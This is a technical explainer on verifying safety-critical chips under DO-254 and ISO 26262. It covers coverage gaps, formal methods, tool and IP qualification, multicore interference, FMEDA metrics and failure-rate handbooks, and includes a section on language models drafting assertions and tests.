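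Butka gives an extreme example of this using a simplified controller for an aircraft's brakes and reverse thrusters. The first requirement is that the reverse thrusters are active when the pilot's switch is on, unless a sensor shows that the aircraft is in the air. The second is that the brakes are active when the brake switch is on. One version of the code does what any reader would expect. The other keeps the brakes on permanently and deploys the reverse thrusters unless the switch and the air sensor are both on, so they would deploy in flight with the switch off.

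Butka could trace both requirements to lines in the faulty version, and the tests reached 100% code coverage and 100% functional coverage, which measures the share of planned functions and situations that the tests have exercised. The requirements stated when each output must be on but never when it must be off. The example is artificial, and most engineers would guess the intended behavior, but some gaps will be less obvious in a chip with hundreds of requirements. Butka's remedy is to define the output for every possible combination of inputs.

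A test can also run faulty code without revealing the fault. Tech Design Forums describes a wrong value that must pass through two switches inside the chip to reach an output. If either switch is set the other way when the test runs the faulty code, the output looks correct and the simulator still marks the code as covered. The paper cites a 1998 study that found only 72% of potentially wrong behaviour was observable even at 100% coverage.

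This matters most in control logic, where many things happen at once. IBM research from the 1970s, cited in the same paper, found about ten design errors per 1,000 gates in such logic, compared with two in circuits that only process a stream of data. The figures are old, but according to the paper the ratio still holds.

On one major microprocessor, engineers found only 4% of the bugs directly through code coverage, or 8% counting its indirect effects, according to a 2006 study that Butka cites. But engineers usually measure coverage late, after other methods have found the easy errors, and Butka considers it most useful for finding obscure ones.

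Butka proposed numerical targets for DAL A, such as 97% functional coverage, but warned that engineers might write tests to raise the figures rather than find errors. The FAA's circular sets no percentages. Under its guidance, the applicant should analyse and justify every gap, which makes it harder to hide a serious one in the last 3%.

### Safety-specific analysis and formal methods

DO-254 describes elemental analysis in its Appendix B, along with two other advanced verification methods. One of these, safety-specific analysis, starts from the hazard. For the heartbeat monitor, the hazard is an actuator that stays on after the processor has failed. Engineers list every circuit that could keep the output on, including the timer, the gate, the latch and the override, and then test those circuits especially hard. This should expose the override block even if the design review missed it. The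 standard leaves the details to the applicant, and the analysis can only find errors that lead to a hazard the engineers have already identified.

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a design has a given property. The engineer usually writes the property as an assertion, a rule that a tool can check, such as "if 10,000 ticks pass without a pulse, the output is off within another 100 ticks". A simulator checks the rule only in the situations someone has chosen to simulate. A model checker, the most common formal tool, considers every possible sequence of inputs. It proves the rule, produces a counterexample or stops without an answer.

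The heartbeat monitor suits this method well because its 14-bit counter and few status bits have fewer than a million possible states. Butka also recommends formal methods for memory controllers, bus interfaces and other control logic, but not for signal processing, where the number of states becomes too large.

Even a formal proof can mislead if its assumptions exclude the failure being checked. Engineers normally tell the tool which inputs cannot occur, so that it doesn't report impossible failures. If they tell it that a pulse always arrives within 0.5 ms, the heartbeat never stops in the model, and the tool proves the assertion without checking any case of a lost heartbeat. Butka therefore wants engineers to check formal results independently by simulation.

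Half of the 12 verification engineers and managers in Butka's poll used formal methods, but only one of their six companies worked in aviation. Siemens, which sells formal tools, partly blames Appendix B for the slow uptake in aviation. Verification Academy's *Understanding Formal Methods for Use in DO-254 Programs*, a Siemens paper, describes the appendix as extremely hard to understand and too focused on software. Project teams fear that using formal methods will attract more scrutiny, and officials are uneasy about approving something they don't fully understand.

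Another Siemens paper, Verification Academy's *Formal Verification for DO-254 (and other Safety-Critical) Designs*, reports that teams often find bugs in the laboratory after running thousands of tests and reaching almost full statement coverage. Siemens has an obvious interest in saying so, but the hidden faults described above would produce that result.

Commercial chip makers have gone further than DO-254 requires, even for products that cannot hurt anyone. Butka found that they routinely combined assertions, random tests and several kinds of coverage, and attributed this to cost. A set of masks, the templates for printing a chip's circuits, cost more than $6 million at the time, and a design error could mean paying for another set. Aviation companies use the same techniques but often don't claim them as certification evidence, partly because a useful tool may not meet the rules for tools.

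### The same steps under ISO 26262

In a car, the heartbeat requirement would be a hardware safety requirement. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), engineers derive such requirements from the vehicle's safety goals through a technical safety concept, which sets out how the whole system will meet those goals. Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers how to write, manage and verify safety requirements in general, and Part 5 applies this to hardware.

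Much of the work is the same as in aviation. Both standards demand two-way links between higher-level and lower-level requirements, and both expect engineers to check the design against them. In their comparison with the first edition of ISO 26262, Schwierz and Forsberg found three differences that matter here:

- **Which requirements count.** DO-254 covers every requirement on the hardware, while ISO 26262 lets a company manage requirements unrelated to safety elsewhere. Schwierz and Forsberg thought that splitting them could lead to more design errors. For example, an engineer who sees only the safety requirements may not know that a convenience feature can drive the same output.
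- **How far the links go.** DO-254 traces requirements down to the detailed design. ISO 26262 stops at the lowest-level component in the hardware architecture. In the example, the links could end at a box labelled "heartbeat monitor" and never reach the timer's code.
- **How hard the developer must look.** ISO 26262 calls for reviews, simulation and tests, but the two found its verification methods less rigorous than those in Appendix B of DO-254.

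The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, added Part 11 on semiconductors. One section gives example techniques for avoiding systematic faults in digital chips, including coding guidelines, coverage-driven simulation and timing analysis. But ISO says Part 11 has "an informative character only", and it allows other interpretations. A chip maker can therefore leave out coverage analysis and still comply if it meets the binding requirements of the other parts in some other way.

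The practical difference is probably smaller than the texts suggest. The respondents in Butka's poll, nearly all from the semiconductor industry, said they would verify a safety-critical chip the same way as any other, but with higher coverage targets and more formal proofs. Unlike the seven FAA objectives, ISO 26262 also requires evidence that a correctly designed heartbeat monitor still protects the car when part of the chip breaks. Developers test this by fault injection.

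### Language models as authors of requirements and tests

Writing requirements, assertions and tests takes skilled people a long time, and researchers have been trying to automate part of this work with large language models. Many have focused on assertions because a formal tool can check them automatically.

An early system, AssertLLM, used one model to read the specification, another to match its terms to the signal names in the design, and a third to write the assertions. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 89% of AssertLLM's assertions were correct in syntax and function. The survey also mentions work on improving requirements for smart electricity grids, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached F1 scores of 79% to 94%. An F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers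 it finds. Today's models are much stronger than these, so the figures are a poor guide to what is possible now.

The 89% also measures less than it appears to, because the researchers checked the assertions against a design already known to be correct, which no real project has. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assertion can be true of such a design and still be useless. For example, "the output is always either on or off" is easy to prove but will never catch an error.

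Their benchmark is closer to a real project. It contains 83 open-source designs, each with 20 versions that have one planted bug and one version that has five. The model is given only the specification in one task. The other task adds the code with five bugs, and the score depends mainly on how many of those bugs the model's assertions expose.

A model that is shown the code may copy the designer's mistakes into its assertions. Suppose the designer has set the heartbeat limit to 15,000 ticks by mistake. The model may write an assertion that the output switches off after 15,000 ticks, and the formal tool will prove it. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general risk for assertions that models derive from finished code. DO-254 has people verify DAL A and B designs independently of the designer to avoid the same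 problem, and a model that works from the code is not independent in that way. A model that works from the specification alone avoids copying the mistake, but it has to guess signal names and exact timing.

Many newer systems feed the formal tool's error messages back to the model so it can retry. Zheng and colleagues found this effective for syntax errors but less so for misunderstandings of the specification, because the tool has no information about what the specification meant. Some researchers now plant bugs in the design to see whether the assertions catch them, which is a better test. The trials are still small, with three designs for the AssertCoder system and five for AssertGen. Saarthi, a team of AI agents that plans the verification, writes the assertions and tries to close coverage gaps, still needs a human engineer for the problems it can't resolve.

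Language models could also help maintain trace tables. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes a database that links each requirement to its implementation, its tests, their evidence and the relevant clause of ISO 26262. Models would read the project's documents and draft the entries, while the database's fixed structure would limit their ability to invent links. This is a design proposal without results. The most important thing to test would be whether the models leave a gap when a link is missing, since an invented link between C-43 and an unrelated test would hide a gap that the table should reveal.

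The FAA's objectives already limit how far a developer can rely on such tools. Under CD-6, the developer must review every test case, whether a person or a model wrote it. If a tool generates tests and uses coverage to decide when the requirements have been tested enough, the FAA treats it as a verification tool, so at DAL A and B the developer must also show that its output can be trusted.

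## Checking design tools and bought-in parts

Chip developers rely on tools and parts from other companies. The developer of the heartbeat monitor buys its design tools from software vendors, may buy a ready-made serial port to put inside the chip, and mounts the finished chip next to a processor that another company designed for phones or cars. These suppliers seldom provide source code or design records, but the developer is still responsible for errors in their products.

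### Tools

DO-254 is stricter about design tools than verification tools because a faulty design tool can put an error into the chip, while a faulty verification tool can only miss one that is already there. Its flow chart sets out questions about each tool, such as the synthesis tool that turns the DAL A monitor's HDL code into gates. AC 20-152A clarifies several of these questions.

The developer records the tool's version, the computer environment it needs and the job it does, and then considers whether anyone will independently assess its output. If so, the developer doesn't have to examine the tool itself, because the assessment should catch the tool's mistakes. For the assessment, the developer might use an equivalence checker from another vendor, which proves mathematically that the gates behave as the HDL code specifies, and then test the physical chip.

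Under the FAA's objective CD-10, the developer must also show that the assessment covers the output sufficiently. It may not if the synthesis tool has removed a duplicate timer, as in the example under CD-5. One working timer gives the same outputs as two, so the equivalence checker can pass the netlist, and the netlist will pass every functional test. The synthesis tool's own report is not independent evidence, so the developer needs another check, such as looking for both timers in the netlist.

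If nobody assesses the output independently, verification tools at DAL C need no further work, and neither do tools that only measure code coverage for elemental analysis. For other tools, the developer can cite past use. The FAA added CD-11 to require data showing that this history is credible and relevant to the proposed use, because some readers took DO-254 to mean that any previous use was enough. Ten successful projects are weak evidence if the new one uses a different version of the tool or an optimisation that the earlier projects did not use.

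EASA, which wrote the guidance jointly with the FAA, accepts a design tool's history of use only as a supplement to other evidence. The developer must still qualify the tool by showing, through tests or analysis, that it gives correct results for the intended use. Design tools at the strictest levels need the most work, and EASA lets developers follow DO-330, a separate standard on qualifying software tools.

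ISO 26262 uses two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection runs from TD1, high confidence that the developer would prevent or notice such an error, to TD3, low confidence. Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
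| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The synthesis tool is TI2 because it can mistranslate the code. With the equivalence checker and the chip tests in place, most engineers would choose TD1, which gives TCL1 and requires no qualification. Without those checks, the tool would be TD3 and TCL3. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 then highly recommends validating the tool or using one whose vendor developed it to a safety standard. At ASIL A and B, it highly recommends two easier methods, one of which is "increased confidence from use". A design tool for a car chip can therefore qualify based on past use, which EASA would not accept for an aircraft chip.

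Under both schemes, a developer who checks a tool's output thoroughly does not have to examine the tool itself. But an engineer who had never thought of the missing timer would choose TD1 in good faith. The same engineer could overlook the timer under CD-10, although the developer would have to justify the coverage to an aviation authority.

### Ready-made design blocks

A chip designer can buy an intellectual property (IP) block, such as a serial port or memory controller, as HDL code ("soft IP"), a netlist ("firm IP") or a finished layout ("hard IP"). EASA warns that suppliers do not develop most of these blocks to aviation standards. The buyer can also introduce errors by connecting a block wrongly, or by synthesizing it without knowing enough about how it works inside.

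Suppose the heartbeat monitor receives its reset commands through a bought-in serial port, which comes as encrypted HDL code. The buyer can set its buffer to hold between 4 and 64 messages. It also has a loopback mode for laboratory tests, which feeds the port's output back into its input. EASA's seven objectives would apply as follows:

| Objective | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
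| IP-1 | Choose a suitable block with adequate documents | Check that the manual covers every mode |
| IP-2 | Assess the supplier and its data | Discover that the supplier tested buffers of 16 and 32 messages, but the monitor needs 64 |
| IP-3 | Make up for missing information or service experience | Review and test the port further because the supplier keeps no list of known errors |
| IP-4 | Plan the verification | Include tests of the 64-message buffer |
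| IP-5 | Put the approach in the certification plan | Name the port's version and format, and the stage at which it enters the design |
| IP-6 | Write requirements for the block's functions, settings and unused features | Require loopback mode to stay off |
| IP-7 | Satisfy DO-254's Appendix B at DAL A and B | Analyse which errors in the port could release the latch that keeps the actuator off |

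The verification plan under IP-4 has to cover the block itself, its implementation and its integration, because errors can enter at each point. The buffer may have a bug that appears at 64 messages. The port may work in simulation but be too slow after place-and-route. Or the port may be correct and fast enough but connected to the wrong clock. The supplier's tests can help find the bug, and if the port follows an industry standard, so can standard test data. Neither helps much with the other two errors, because the supplier has never seen the monitor.

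A developer who wants to rely on requirements-based tests alone must write a complete set of requirements for the block, almost as if it had designed the block itself, which removes much of the saving from buying it. Encryption may also prevent the developer from measuring code coverage inside the port. EASA therefore allows safety-specific analysis under IP-7. In loopback mode, for example, the monitor would receive its own messages and might mistake one for a reset command, so an engineer who starts from that hazard has good reason to test the mode thoroughly, even without seeing the code.

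### Finished chips and their hidden interfaces

When engineers built a computer from a separate processor, memory controller and bus interface, they could probe the tracks between them. If the memory controller carried out two of the processor's commands in the wrong order, the probe would show it. EASA notes that chip makers now put such functions on a single chip, so users can no longer reach the interfaces. Engineers might see the same error only as a wrong value at an output pin, perhaps several seconds later.

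DO-254 gives little guidance on checking bought-in parts. Under the standard, developers should verify them "through the overall design process". In *Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, Berthon, Mutuel and Marchand (2020) found the meaning of this phrase unclear. Mutuel (2017) explained in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Airborne Electronic Hardware Assurance Methods* that chip makers can no longer test a chip exhaustively before production, so validation has to continue while customers use it. Some makers don't disclose that a part contains a small controller running its own software, and avionics companies often discover the controller late, when a redesign is expensive.

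EASA's objectives for finished chips therefore focus on how the developer uses them. The developer decides which chips are complex, counting functions it won't use (COTS-1). For complex chips, it needs a process for selecting parts and following the manufacturer's changes (COTS-2). It must justify any use outside the datasheet's limits (COTS-3) and deal with any internal code that the manufacturer has not qualified (COTS-4). It reports the chip's failure modes to the system safety assessors (COTS-6), and defines and verifies how it will use the chip (COTS-7). At DAL A and B, it must also show that unused functions can't disturb the ones in use, and plan for a critical setting being changed by accident (COTS-8).

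COTS-5 concerns errata, the manufacturer's list of known errors. For example, a timer might miss an event if the software writes to it at the same moment. The hardware engineers have to decide whether this could happen in their system. If the fix is a software change, they must pass it to the software team, which has to verify it.

Engineers often plot how many new entries appear in a chip's errata list over time, and a falling rate suggests that the chip is maturing. Berthon and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but warn that undiscovered errors may remain.

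The developer can also design the surrounding system to tolerate a faulty chip. SAE International's *Methods to Address Specific Issues Related to COTS Electronic Components* lists this as a recommended practice. Aviation engineers call such protection a safety net, and Berthon and colleagues point out that it must suit the errors it is meant to catch. Since the developer doesn't know what errors are inside the chip, the safety net can only guard against broad kinds of failure. The heartbeat monitor, for example, catches a processor that stops, but not one that keeps sending pulses on time while giving wrong commands.

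Berthon and colleagues treat a simple microprocessor as an exception to much of this. Software controls it only through a published set of instructions, so thorough testing of the software on the actual processor also tests the hardware it uses. That argument is weaker for a chip with several cores, because software on one core can affect another without sending it any instructions.

### Multicore processors

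IBM introduced the first multicore processor in 2001, but such chips took about 20 years to reach aircraft, according to *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026). The main obstacle was timing. Cores usually share memory and internal connections, so they sometimes have to wait for each other. Suppose a flight-control program must finish within 10 ms and needs 6 ms when it runs alone. If a second core is loading map data from the same memory, the program might need 12 ms. This failure appears only when both programs run together, so testing each one separately would not reveal it.

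The guidance is in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), which the two authorities harmonised. At DAL A and B, the developer must identify every "interference channel", meaning any platform feature through which programs could disturb each other, and verify the remedy for each one that matters. The developer must also show that the programs' combined worst-case demands do not exceed what the chip can supply, and provide a way to detect failures inside the chip and contain their effects within the equipment. At DAL C, the developer may usually skip the interference analysis but must then test all the programs running together.

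The FAA prefers tests on the real chip, because a simulation of the chip's proprietary internals is less likely to be accurate. Developers may test programs separately if the platform has robust partitioning, which guarantees each program its own share of time and resources whatever the others do. Separate testing would make later changes much cheaper, since a new map program would not require new timing tests of the flight controls. But Sharp and colleagues note that some in the industry now doubt whether robust partitioning can be achieved on multicore chips.

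This guidance exempts cores in lockstep, which run the same program side by side so that a circuit can compare their results, from its objectives. It also does not cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core works on several programs at once, because the FAA thinks that neither industry nor the authorities understand it well enough yet.

Sharp and colleagues observe that the guidance specifies what to achieve but not how. One core may get quicker access to memory because of its position on the chip. The manufacturer may reveal this only under a non-disclosure agreement, and the applicant can't show the evidence to the regulator unless the agreement includes the regulator. Engineers can also measure interference by running programs on the other cores that deliberately overload the shared memory, but the longest delay they provoke may be shorter than the longest one possible.

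### A safety element out of context

Automotive companies that buy chips often get more help, because many chip makers design for safety uses from the start. ISO 26262 uses the term "safety element out of context" for a chip designed for an assumed use rather than for a particular vehicle. The chip maker gives the customer a list of its "assumptions of use". Under the definition that the chip maker Microchip gives its customers, the company that integrates the chip must verify and fulfil every assumption.

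Intel (2022) mapped its ISO 26262 records to DO-254 and offers avionics customers reliability data and reports on failures in the field. Intel says the package supports certification up to DAL A. The customer must still check whether assumptions made for a car hold in an aircraft.

An assumption can be false even after both the chip maker and its customer have checked it. Suppose a microcontroller tests its own error detector each time it starts. The chip maker calculates that this is often enough if starts are at most 12 hours apart. In the safety manual, it states the assumption as "the self-test runs once per driving cycle". A steering supplier confirms that its unit runs the test whenever the driver switches the car on, and marks the assumption as fulfilled, although the car could stay on for more than 12 hours.

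The supplier later sells the same unit for driverless taxis, which stay switched on for a week at a time. The self-test still runs once per driving cycle, so the supplier's checklist entry remains true. But a broken error detector can now go unnoticed for 168 hours, 14 times the chip maker's 12-hour limit. Assessors would find the chip maker's calculation sound and the steering supplier's checklist complete, but the limit appears only in the calculation, which the supplier may never have seen.

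Putting the limit in the safety manual would prevent this mistake. It is harder to guard against assumptions the chip maker never noticed it was making, because the customer can check only the ones the manual lists.

### Reused hardware and service history

Aircraft developers also reuse their own hardware from approved products. Under objective CD-12, the developer must check that the earlier approval still applies. It may no longer apply if the hardware or design tools have changed, if the new aircraft uses the hardware differently, or if a failure would have more serious effects there. For example, a monitor approved at DAL C for a cabin fan would need more evidence before it could protect a wing actuator at DAL A.

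A good record can be misleading after such a change. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its navigation software had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so one value became too large for the 16 bits set aside for it. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

Sales figures for a bought-in chip raise the same difficulty. Suppose a million units of a microcontroller are used in washing machines, and each runs 1,000 hours a year for five years. Those five billion hours are good evidence of manufacturing quality and of how often the chip fails in a washing machine, provided that owners report failures, but many will just restart a machine that freezes.

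The hours of use are much weaker evidence about design errors. If the aircraft will use the serial port at full speed while the timer is running, and no washing machine does, the washing machines provide no relevant experience of that combination, however many are sold. The maker may also have revised the chip during those five years, so that the early units differ in design from those on sale now.

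DO-254 accepts service experience data from outside aviation and notes that wide, successful use may give confidence that a design is free of errors. EASA's criterion for design blocks is narrower, requiring reliable operation in the applicant's specific use. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, tried to develop a step-by-step procedure for comparing old and new uses. The applicant looks for differences in configuration, connections, operating modes, environment, and the range and rate of the data. Most paths through the procedure end with the applicant discarding the service history, and the researchers thought it would be usable only in some cases at DAL D. They also proposed judging the system as a whole and requiring a minimum period of service for each level, but said this needed more research.

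Even when all of a part's service hours are relevant, there are rarely enough to demonstrate a target of one failure in a billion hours. Service history is more useful for choosing a part. At DAL A and B, developers must consider a complex chip's maturity when they select it. A chip that has been on sale for five years usually has a longer errata list than a new one, so engineers know about more of its errors and can design around them.

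## Calculating whether random faults are covered

A chip with no design errors can still break in use, or a stray particle can flip one of its bits. Under ISO 26262, developers therefore calculate how often random hardware faults would cause a hazard despite the chip's safety mechanisms, the circuits and software that detect or tolerate faults. DO-254 has no such metrics for a single chip. Aircraft engineers instead include the chip's failure rate when they check whether the whole system meets its probability target.

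### Kinds of fault

Engineers start from the safety goal, here that the steering must not turn by itself, and sort the chip's possible faults by what each could do to it. Bağbaba (2022), in *Methods to Optimize Functional Safety Assessment for Automotive Integrated Circuits*, explains the standard's classes, which would apply to a steering chip as follows:

- **Safe fault:** it cannot cause the hazard. For example, a transistor breaks in a debugging port that the car never uses.
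- **Single-point fault:** it causes the hazard by itself, in a part of the chip that has no safety mechanism. The sign bit of the torque reading sticks at 1 in an unprotected register.
- **Residual fault:** the part has a safety mechanism, but this fault gets past it. Three bits flip in one memory word, and the error-correcting code can handle only two.
- **Detected fault:** a safety mechanism catches it in time, so it could do harm only together with another fault. One bit flips in the same memory, and the code corrects and reports it.
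- **Latent fault:** it does no harm alone and nobody notices it. The circuit that compares two processor cores breaks and always reports that they agree. The car steers normally until one of the cores fails too.

The standard also has a class for faults the driver perceives, such as steering that becomes heavier, but the chip maker Texas Instruments considers that class inapplicable to a chip on its own.

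Safety mechanisms can also break, so *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms* divides them into active and passive parts. An error corrector is active, and it can cause the hazard by itself if it flips good bits. An alarm line is passive, so a break in it matters only when there is another fault to report.

### The analysis table and the three metrics

Engineers record the results in a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), usually a large spreadsheet. Each row covers one way that one part can fail, and lists the failure rate, the share of safe faults, the safety mechanism and its diagnostic coverage. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the mechanism detects or controls. Failure rates are in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

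Stohmann and Ferlini's *Making Autonomous Cars Safe* shows such a table for a small processor. It calculates each part's permanent fault rate by multiplying a fixed rate per logic gate by the number of gates, so an instruction decoder with 326 gates gets about 0.004 FIT. Engineers then divide each part's rate among its failure modes. If they have no data for this, under ISO 26262 they can divide it equally or use expert judgement, but should check how much the choice affects the result. For example, if a part has two failure modes with 99% and 60% coverage, an equal split gives 79.5% coverage overall, but a 90:10 split gives 95.1%.

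A steering chip with only two parts and no safe faults would have this table:

| Part | Failure rate (FIT) | Safety mechanism | Diagnostic coverage | Residual rate (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 200 | Lockstep cores | 99% | 2.0 |
| Memory | 300 | Error-correcting code | 99.9% | 0.3 |
| Total | 500 | | | 2.3 |

Engineers calculate three metrics from these figures:

- **Single-point fault metric** = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) ÷ total rate
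- **Latent fault metric** = 1 − latent rate ÷ (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)
- **PMHF** (Probabilistic Metric for random Hardware Failures) ≈ single-point rate + residual rate + rate of dangerous double faults

All the rates refer to safety-related hardware only. In the standard's hardware volume, ISO (2018) gives these targets:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
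| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| PMHF | Under 100 FIT | Under 100 FIT | Under 10 FIT |

The ASIL B targets and the ASIL C latent-fault target are only recommendations. ASIL A has no targets, although Bağbaba and Stohmann and Ferlini both list 1,000 FIT for it. A company can derive its own targets from a similar design it trusts, or judge each part's contribution instead of using PMHF.

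The steering chip has no single-point faults, so its single-point fault metric is 1 − 2.3 ÷ 500, or 99.54%, which passes ASIL D. If the logic's coverage were 97%, 6 FIT would be uncovered in the logic and 6.3 FIT in the whole chip. The metric would then be 98.74%, and the chip would fail ASIL D even though 6.3 FIT is under the 10 FIT limit.

Both figures are needed because a chip can pass one and fail the other. A small chip with a total rate of 9 FIT and no protection would meet the 10 FIT target, but its single-point fault metric would be zero. A large chip with 5,000 FIT and 99.5% coverage would pass on the metric but leave 25 FIT uncovered, which is over the target.

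If 40 FIT of the first chip's faults are latent, the latent fault metric is 1 − 40 ÷ 497.7, or 91.96%, which also passes. How much these faults add to PMHF depends on how long each one stays in the car. ISO counts the rest of the vehicle's life if nobody notices the fault, but suggests assuming 20 trips if an amber warning light comes on and one trip if the light is red. Engineers often combine the faults in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures lead to a hazard. The *In Compliance* article *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO* explains that the tree must include double faults, including latent ones, to give a correct PMHF.

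For the steering chip, a rough upper limit is enough. Rajaram's *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates per IEC 62380* reproduces a usage profile from a reliability handbook in which a car runs for about 500 hours a year, or 7,500 hours in 15 years. A latent fault could appear at any time in that period, so on average it is present for half of it, or 3,750 hours. Multiplying 40 FIT by 500 FIT and 3,750 hours gives 0.075 FIT, which raises PMHF only from 2.3 to about 2.4 FIT. Doubling the latent faults would hardly change PMHF, so only the latent fault metric would reveal a chip whose safety mechanisms tend to break unnoticed.

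Because the single-point fault metric is a ratio, a designer could improve it by adding hardware. The failing chip has 6.3 FIT uncovered out of 500. Adding 130 FIT of circuitry that cannot cause the hazard by itself raises the total to 630 FIT and the metric to 99%, but the car is no safer. ISO requires a review to make sure unnecessary hardware does not skew the result. It also warns that wires, fuses and connectors can have such high failure rates that they hide poor coverage in the chips, and suggests a separate target for each kind of hardware.

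Average coverage can also be high even when one part is poorly covered. At ASIL C and D, any part with coverage below 90% needs a separate argument that its dangerous faults are rare enough. However, ISO 26262 lets engineers treat a whole microcontroller as one part, so this rule may not apply to a poorly covered block inside it.

### One chip's share of 10 FIT

The 10 FIT target applies to a whole vehicle function, which ISO calls an item. Unintended steering could also come from the torque sensor, the power supply or the circuit that drives the motor, and all of them share the 10 FIT. In their example, Stohmann and Ferlini allow under 10 FIT for the item, under 1 FIT at the next level down and under 0.1 FIT below that.

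If the carmaker allows the steering chip 1 FIT, the chip's 2.3 FIT is too high, even though it passes the single-point fault metric. The memory already uses 0.3 FIT of that allowance, so the logic's coverage would have to rise above 99.65%. A chip maker that doesn't know who its customers will be has to guess what share they will allow.

Checks elsewhere in the system can also raise coverage. ISO describes a chip whose analogue-to-digital converter has no protection of its own, so the chip maker counts the converter's coverage as zero. In the car, the converter is part of a control loop, and software checks whether its readings are consistent, so the system supplier can claim higher coverage.

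ISO 26262 relaxes the target for functions that involve several complete systems. An automated driving function might use the existing steering, braking and engine systems, each designed to its own 10 FIT target. Up to ten such systems may each keep that target, so the function could reach 100 FIT and still comply at ASIL D. This spares companies from redesigning proven systems, but it also makes the permitted risk depend partly on how many systems perform the function.

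### Safety mechanisms

Lockstep cores are a common way to protect a processor. If their comparator finds a mismatch, one core is wrong but the comparator can't identify which, so the system usually goes into a safe state, such as steering without assistance. With three cores, two can outvote a faulty one and carry on, but this uses more chip area and power.

Duplicating a large memory would be expensive, so designers store a few check bits with each word instead. Seven check bits are enough to correct any single flipped bit in a 32-bit word and detect any two. But if a broken address decoder fetches the wrong word, that word's check bits still match it, so the checker passes it. Bağbaba warns that a coverage figure for the memory cells may therefore be wrong for the decoder.

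Self-tests check for permanent damage. The chip can contain a test circuit, or the processor can run a library of test programs and compare the results with known answers. These tests miss most transient faults, which are gone by the time the test runs. For one set of processor registers, Stohmann and Ferlini assign a software test 95% coverage of permanent faults and 0% coverage of transient ones. A test that runs only when the car starts also can't detect a fault during the drive in time to prevent a swerve. It is more useful for finding latent faults, such as the comparator that always reports agreement, because it cuts the time they can stay hidden from years to a single trip.

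A watchdog is a timer that the software must reset regularly. Like the heartbeat monitor, it usually misses a processor that runs on time but produces wrong numbers. Cha, Garg and colleagues tested the processor and cache of a car chip in *Complex Safety Mechanisms Require Interoperability and Automation For Validation And Metric Closure*. Of the faults that the chip's safety mechanisms detected, software self-tests caught 81%, error-correcting memory 18% and the watchdog under 2%. These shares depend on the design, and this core relied mostly on self-tests for protection.

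Designers combine the mechanisms because each covers different faults. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* gives the example of the D45-SE, a processor core that the assessor SGS-TÜV Saar certified to ASIL D in 2025. It has lockstep cores, error-correcting memory and separate protection for its internal connections.

### Common-cause failure

Lockstep detects a fault only if the two cores' outputs differ. A brief dip in the supply voltage can make both cores miss the same signal and calculate the same wrong torque, so the comparator finds no difference. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

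Even a small share of such failures matters at ASIL D. If 1% of the steering chip's 200 FIT of logic faults affect both cores in the same way, the comparator misses 2 FIT. The logic's coverage then cannot exceed 99%, even if the comparator detects every other fault.

Designers reduce the risk by placing the cores apart on the chip and monitoring the clock and supply voltage. They often run the second core a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a disturbance hits the two at different points in the program.

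ISO 26262 requires PMHF to include hardware failures that disable a part and its safety mechanism together. A shared clock circuit has a failure rate, so engineers can add that rate to the table. Estimating how often a voltage dip will produce two identical wrong answers is much harder. Engineers therefore examine such dependencies mainly by listing them and arguing that the countermeasures are adequate, and a chip can have excellent metrics even if that argument is poor.

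### Where the failure rates come from

The calculation needs each part's base failure rate, before any protection is added. ISO 26262 allows three sources for this rate: a recognised handbook, statistics from chips returned by customers, or expert judgement against criteria that the company set in advance. Return statistics should have a confidence level of at least 70%.

Rajaram of Texas Instruments says returned chips are seldom enough, because a new chip has no returns when it goes on sale and many chip makers never get all their failed chips back. According to *Failure Analysis and Field Failures* (2007), returned chips generally have different failures from those that tests produce, and a few returns are not enough to correct a handbook's failure rates.

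Texas Instruments therefore uses handbooks. With Siemens's SN 29500, the engineer looks up a reference rate for the type of chip and number of transistors, then multiplies it by factors for temperature, voltage and use. IEC's *Reliability data handbook* (2004), known as IEC TR 62380, adds together separate rates for the silicon, the package and electrical overstress. IEC has withdrawn the handbook, but its method is still used because ISO included it in the semiconductor volume of ISO 26262.

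IEC TR 62380 and SN 29500 can give quite different figures for the same chip. For the LM51231-Q1, an analogue car chip, Texas Instruments (2022) lists 16 FIT under IEC TR 62380, including 9 for the package. The SN 29500 starting figure is 30 FIT at 75°C, which the customer then adjusts for the actual conditions. Although the SN 29500 total is higher, Rajaram considers its package estimates too optimistic because they leave out the solder joints.

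MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook that ISO also accepts, dates from the 1960s and was last updated in 1995, when the smallest features on a chip were about 500 nanometres across. They were 22 nanometres across when Peter, Das and Pecht wrote *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (2015). The paper reports that when engineers applied an early version's model for a 4-kilobit memory to a 64-kilobit one, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds, or about 277 billion FIT. Peter, Das and Pecht call continued use of such handbooks misleading and doubt that a newer edition would help.

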